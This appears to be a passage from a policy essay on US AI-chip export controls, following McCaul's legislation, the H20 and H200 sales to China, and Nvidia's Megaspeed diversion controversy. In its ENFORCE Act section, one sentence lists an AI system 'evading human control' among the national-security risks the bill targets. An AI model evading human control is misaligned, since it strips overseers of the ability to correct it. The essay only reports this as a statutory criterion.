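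The bill also deals with "is informed" letters, private notices in which BIS tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS can send one overnight, without writing a rule. In 2023, McCaul's staff suspected BIS of using the letters to prevent tougher action by other departments. By April 2026, McCaul was stressing the harm to business. He said in remarks published by his office that one company receives a letter while a competitor "operates freely" without knowing the rules have changed.

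Under H.R. 8284, applications that result from such a letter would go through the usual review by several departments. Once BIS issued a licence under a letter, the letter would lapse after 60 days unless the government published it or turned it into a regulation. McCaul described this as forcing private letters to become public rules, but the 60 days start only when BIS grants a licence, so a letter under which it grants none could stay secret indefinitely. If officials missed the deadline, the restriction would lapse, even though the bill is meant to strengthen controls.

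The last main change in McCaul's bill is to BIS's technical advisory committees, which he complained consisted "solely of industry voices". The bill would divide each committee equally among industry specialists, national security experts and academics, and require the minutes of its meetings to be sent to Congress.

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 43 votes to 1, according to Legilist's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). In June, McCaul proposed adding a weaker version to a larger bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the three kinds of adviser but dropped the equal split, so industry could hold most of the seats again. It also dropped the requirements to send minutes to Congress and to consult other departments on the presumption of denial.

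### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

On 29 August 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a chip that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. The October 7 rules were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips that advanced, and critics could point to the chip as proof that the controls had failed. McCaul and Gallagher replied on 6 October in a letter to Jake Sullivan. "Export controls are not failing national security," they wrote in text accompanying the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), and they blamed the bureaucracy that ran the controls.

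They asked BIS to finish updating the October 7 rules, which it did 11 days later, and to require licences for cloud computing, through which Chinese firms could rent chips they could not buy. They also wanted sanctions to cut SMIC and Huawei off from all American technology and the American financial system.

McCaul's explanation of SMIC's progress begins with the terms of its 2020 Entity List entry. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely" needed to make chips of 10 nanometres or below. Much chipmaking equipment can make both older and newer chips, so it is not uniquely needed for the newer ones. McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio warned at the time that the wording might restrict almost nothing.

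He returned to the subject in a November 2024 letter to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). He wrote that the presumption of denial by then covered only SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line. BIS could refuse a machine for SMIC South and license the same machine for a neighbouring SMIC plant. McCaul cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that a "wafer bridge" joined the two buildings, so SMIC could move wafers between them during production. A machine licensed for the neighbouring plant could then be used to make advanced chips without leaving that plant.

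McCaul called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun" for a breach of American law. He asked BIS to inspect every SMIC plant and, if China refused, to suspend the company's licences.

The chip alone does not prove a breach, because SMIC could have made it with machines it bought legally before October 2022. McCaul partly conceded this when he wrote that BIS had probably approved enough licences for SMIC to stockpile what it needed. If so, the fault lay in generous licensing, and SMIC may have broken no rule. His broader complaint about enforcement is better supported. Seagate, an American hard-drive maker, illegally sold Huawei more than $1 billion of goods, and BIS fined it $300 million, payable over five years.

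The critics saw the same chip as evidence that China was replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones. Huawei turned to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, after the 2020 controls restricted its foreign suppliers, and its orders supported SMIC, as the critics had predicted. McCaul's account is compatible with this, because Huawei may have replaced a foreign chipmaker with a Chinese one that still relied on American machines.

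The disagreement is about the machines at SMIC South, and an inventory of them would do much to settle it. If the line contained American equipment that BIS had licensed for an older plant, that would confirm diversion. Equipment from before the controls would suggest stockpiling. If Chinese machines did the difficult steps, such as printing and etching the circuits, the critics would have the better explanation. It would also help to see what happens when American companies stop supplying parts and repairs, since a factory that depends on them should start to produce fewer working chips.

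China can block the inspections that would provide such an inventory, but the equipment makers' own sales and service records could help answer part of the question. The answer also affects the costs of stricter enforcement, which would slow a factory that runs on diverted American machines but would mostly cost American companies sales if the factory can now operate without them.

### Asking allies to share the cost

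In April 2026, McCaul told the Foreign Affairs Committee that American companies faced "real financial sacrifices" while allies filled the gap they left in sales to China. "We are shooting our own industry in the foot," he said. He blamed the Biden administration for relying on trust, and contrasted this with an "ironclad" signed agreement that he said the first Trump administration had obtained from the Dutch and Japanese governments. His 2023 review gave a different history. It described Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbying the Dutch under Trump, but dated the three-country deal on chipmaking equipment to January 2023, when Biden was president.

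His remedy was the MATCH Act, which Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, had introduced on 2 April. Under the original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), American officials would have 60 days to list the Chinese factories to cut off and the equipment that China cannot make well in large quantities. The equipment list would have to include all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, one of ASML's main products. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allied governments to ban the same exports, along with repairs and software updates for machines already in the listed factories.

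After 150 days, officials would have to certify that the allies had complied. If any had not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment. It would claim authority over foreign machines that contain any controlled American parts, or restrict the use of those parts. The United States could lift its controls for an ally that later adopted equal ones.

Baumgartner softened the bill before the committee considered it. His *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave diplomats 240 days and replaced outright denial with a presumption of denial. It also barred officials from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over competitors in allied countries, which addresses the industry's complaint about backfilling.

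Equal controls would stop Dutch and Japanese companies from taking sales that American companies must refuse, but the American companies would not recover those sales. The bill would also extend American controls to more American equipment, so Lam Research and its American competitors could lose more business in China, and Chinese equipment makers would gain customers. The original bill tried to limit that gain by also cutting off the Chinese equipment makers from American and allied components.

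The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, raised serious concerns, People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, which has an interest in publicising disputes between allies. Sjoerdsma said his priority was to get the act removed from the annual American defence bill, because its inclusion had made it much more likely to pass.

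## What happened when chip sales to China were reopened, 2025 to 2026

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again, and in August it settled the terms. Nvidia could sell the H20, and its American rival AMD could sell its MI308 chip, if each company gave the government 15% of the revenue. It was now possible to test the chipmakers' argument that Chinese customers would keep buying American chips if Washington let them, and McCaul's argument that such sales would help China's armed forces.

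Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that administration officials and Nvidia both said selling chips to China was good for national security because Chinese companies would rely on American technology instead of Huawei's. Yet the White House's AI Action Plan, published in the same month as the reversal, called for denying adversaries advanced AI computing power. The revenue share also added to the conflict of interest that McCaul's allies saw in the Commerce Department, since the government now earned money from the sales it approved.

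In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also export the H200, its second most advanced AI chip, for a payment of 25%, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected on security grounds and called for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. BIS issued a final rule dated 13 January 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee entered into the record of a hearing on the sales, according to a Citizen Portal summary. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reported that by May the government had approved licences for the H200.

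The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but in mid-2026 it was still far better than anything China could make in large numbers. In late 2025 the administration did block the B30A, a scaled-down chip that Nvidia had hoped to sell in China.

ChinaTechNews (2026), a trade site, paraphrased a December 2026 television interview in which McCaul said he had been vocal about the Nvidia and AMD licences a year earlier and had warned that they could harm national security. In September 2025, after the H20 sales resumed, Axios described John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, as the one China hawk still trying to influence the White House in public. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because McCaul's "year earlier" fits the H200 decision better than the H20 one.

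### Whether Chinese buyers came back

Chip sales to China mostly did not resume at first. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that by late 2025 the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" there, according to Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*, an item on an investors' news feed. Beijing had banned foreign AI chips, tightened checks at its ports and pushed domestic production. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who met Huang in December 2025, said that Nvidia "currently do not sell chips in China", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*. Nvidia's forecast for early 2026 also assumed no data-centre chip sales there.

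Chinese demand had not gone away, though. A congressional committee's licence records show that exporters asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. It is unclear how many of those were delivered. Applications show only what sellers hope to sell, but companies would have had little reason to ask for so many if Chinese customers were content with domestic chips.

This counts against the industry's argument that American controls cause China to substitute its own chips. In late 2025 Beijing was keeping out the H20 even though Washington was allowing its sale. In December Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion already spent, according to House testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. If access to American chips reduced China's desire for its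 own, the effect was too small to show in Beijing's spending.

Critics of the controls can reply that three years of American restrictions and a sudden ban in April 2025 had already given Beijing good reason to expect another ban, and that reopening sales would not make American supply look dependable again. Huang's figure of 0% also reflects the American bans on Nvidia's better chips, so it does not measure how much of the market Nvidia lost to Beijing's own policy. The reopening therefore cannot show what China would have done without the earlier controls, but it does make it harder to argue that Washington can recover the market just by relaxing the rules.

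The reopening also complicates the claim that chipmakers do less research when they lose Chinese sales. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers such as Nvidia to offer their chips to American buyers before foreign ones. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill, MeriTalk reported. Major cloud companies had supported it, which suggests they were worried about getting enough chips. When American customers are waiting for the same chips, a seller that loses a Chinese order can fill an American one, and its revenue may hardly change.

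### What the sales might have done for China's military

Huang answered McCaul's military argument by saying that China did not need Nvidia's chips for its armed forces. In May 2026, after travelling to Beijing with Trump, he said that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs. Those needs are much smaller than the needs of a whole AI industry, so a country can have enough chips for its weapons designers while its technology companies run short. Fox Business nevertheless took the remark to mean that American policy had forced China into self-sufficiency.

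FDD's testimony disputed Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in AI. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core AI technology, and in October he called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips. Xi had reason to stress the gap, since he was calling for more effort and money to close it, but his statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that China already had all the computing power it wanted.

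If Huang is right that China's military needs relatively few chips, it will be hard to keep them from the military by controlling civilian sales, because a small number is easy to smuggle. The better argument for controls would then be that they slow China's whole AI sector, on which its military can draw. McCaul's point about military-civil fusion supports the same argument. But the licensed sales of 2025 and 2026 can have helped that sector only to the extent that the chips arrived. If Beijing kept most of them out, the reopening brought American companies little revenue and did little to help China's military.

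### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

In November 2026, attention moved from licensed sales to diversion. Megaspeed, a technology company in Singapore, had bought chips from Nvidia, and lawmakers asked whether some had gone on to China.

Megaspeed raises a different problem from the H20 and H200 licences. Under the 2023 rules, a Chinese company needed a licence for controlled chips wherever it took delivery, but a genuinely Singaporean buyer usually did not. If Megaspeed passed as one and then sent chips to China, BIS may never have had an application to refuse. Stricter review of licence applications, which McCaul had long demanded, would not have helped much then. BIS would have needed to know who controlled the buyer and where the chips were.

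Huang answered questions under oath from two House committees on 1 December. The session lasted nearly 12 hours, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026), and he spent much of it saying he did not know or could not recall. The committees' Republican majority published its account that evening in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to that account, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why the sales had stopped. He had thought Megaspeed had "good operations", and he said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and checking customers.

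In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, and he called it a "complex problem". When the committees repeatedly asked whether he stood by the 2025 statement, he pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. The change helps McCaul's side, because Nvidia's assurances about diversion had been part of the case for selling more. It does not show what happened at Megaspeed, or that Nvidia knew of any diversion there.

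Huang also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips, and he would defer to the government on military uses of his technology. McCaul's 2023 review had already reported that a state-owned institute imported Nvidia chips for China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory. Huang had previously sounded certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, though a chief executive might not know about every such case.

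Huang still made the economic argument. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), he answered that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. This went well beyond the sales the administration had approved, but it followed from his argument a year earlier for selling the most advanced American chips everywhere so that foreign developers would stay dependent on them. Asked whether Nvidia was helping China train AI models on Blackwells, he said he did not know.

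### McCaul's charge of "borderline treason"

After Huang's interview, McCaul called the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China "borderline treason and espionage", according to KPRC AM 950, drawing on a report in The Hill. He said the chips were improving weapons that China could use against the United States, and that the main question was "how much damage was in fact done" by sales worth tens of billions of dollars.

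Huang denied that the Megaspeed executive was a spy and said he had never given her sensitive information. Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reports a slightly weaker denial, that he did not believe she was one. Nvidia promised to "fully cooperate" with any investigation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had indicated that the government was looking into whether American AI chips had reached restricted countries.

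McCaul's charge conflates approved exports with diverted chips. The government approved the H20 and H200 exports and arranged to take a share of the money, so if those sales were wrong, much of the responsibility lies with the officials who allowed them. But anyone who knowingly sent diverted chips to China without a licence broke the law. The figure of tens of billions of dollars is also uncertain. The 879,868 approved chips would have brought in $20 billion at an average price of about $22,700, which is possible for chips of this kind, but nobody has shown that they were all delivered. McCaul may also have been counting diverted chips or sales from earlier years.

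He gave a fuller account on 3 December, when CBS recorded an interview with him and three other House Republicans for *Face the Nation*. As ChinaTechNews paraphrased it, McCaul said he had met Huang privately and warned him about Nvidia's advanced AI chips. He accused Huang of selling national security to China through a "shell corporation" that existed only on paper and was run by a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The account of the private warning comes from McCaul himself. His description of the company, Megaspeed, conflicts with Huang's belief that it had good operations, and the investigations had not settled who was right.

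His colleagues spread the blame more widely. Don Bacon of Nebraska asked who had approved the sales and whether Lutnick had authorised them, and said Republicans had mostly acted as a rubber stamp for two years. Mike Turner of Ohio complained that the administration had not given Congress the information it needed. These complaints apply to McCaul's own party and president, and they resemble his older criticism of BIS more than the treason charge does.

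### Whether the ENFORCE Act would have stopped it

In the same interview, McCaul said that his ENFORCE Act would have stopped much of the conduct, but that the Senate had kept it out of the defence bill. He had introduced the act in May 2024 with Moolenaar and two Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild. The bill's text does not support much of his claim.

According to the *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) from McCaul's own House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS could already stop exports of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. But it lacked clear authority over AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its most powerful model to China without applying for a licence. The bill was meant to give BIS that authority.

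The bill, recorded in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI legislation, focused on "covered" AI systems, meaning those that could pose a serious risk to national security, for example by making it much easier to build biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The Commerce Secretary would have had a year to write a permanent definition. An AI system could include hardware as well as software and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The bill also covered "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government had identified as essential to national security. Officials could perhaps have used these provisions to control chips, but BIS already controlled the chips in question under existing law.

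The powers were also optional: the President "may" control the activities of Americans relating to these systems and "may" require them to get a licence. In its summary, the committee stressed that the bill would give BIS authority "without requiring BIS to do so". The administration could therefore still have licensed the H200 if the bill had been law.

The bill also wouldn't have done much about smuggling, which was already illegal. It contained no money for inspectors, no higher penalties and no requirement to track chips after a sale. It might have done more about technical help, because it would have let the government require Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence before supporting the development or use of a covered AI system. If Nvidia's engineers were helping a Chinese laboratory train a dangerous enough model, the government could have used that power to stop them, but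 it would still have had to find out and decide to act. McCaul agreed with his interviewer, Margaret Brennan, that enforcement of any new law would still depend on the president.

### The chip bills in early December 2026

Other bills targeted the sales more directly. After Trump approved the H200, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who succeeded McCaul as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. His draft would have required the government to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Notice alone would not have blocked the H200, but it would have forced the administration to defend the sales beforehand. Senators introduced a version of the bill on 30 April 2026.

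The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad. Of these bills, it comes closest to addressing the problem that Megaspeed allegedly presents, because tracking would show whether a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore is there.

Mast's committee approved versions of both bills and of the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. In July, Senate leaders put all three into a proposed package of changes to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). McCaul's licensing bill, H.R. 8284, was not one of the three. The package would ban sales of chips like the Blackwell to countries such as China for 18 months, down from two years in the earlier version. The technology industry opposed all three bills, and the administration had not publicly stated its position. Senate Democrats voted against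 opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Huang's resignation gave the chip measures new support. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that day that consensus was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China (CNA, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, however, Tiahrt (2026) urged fellow Republicans to keep the controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

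The chip measures were still not law on 4 December, when Mast and Moolenaar released the transcript of Huang's interview and called on Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. The Senate Banking Committee had asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December about the Commerce Department's role in the sales. In January, control of Congress was due to change, any bill that had not passed would lapse, and McCaul would leave the House.
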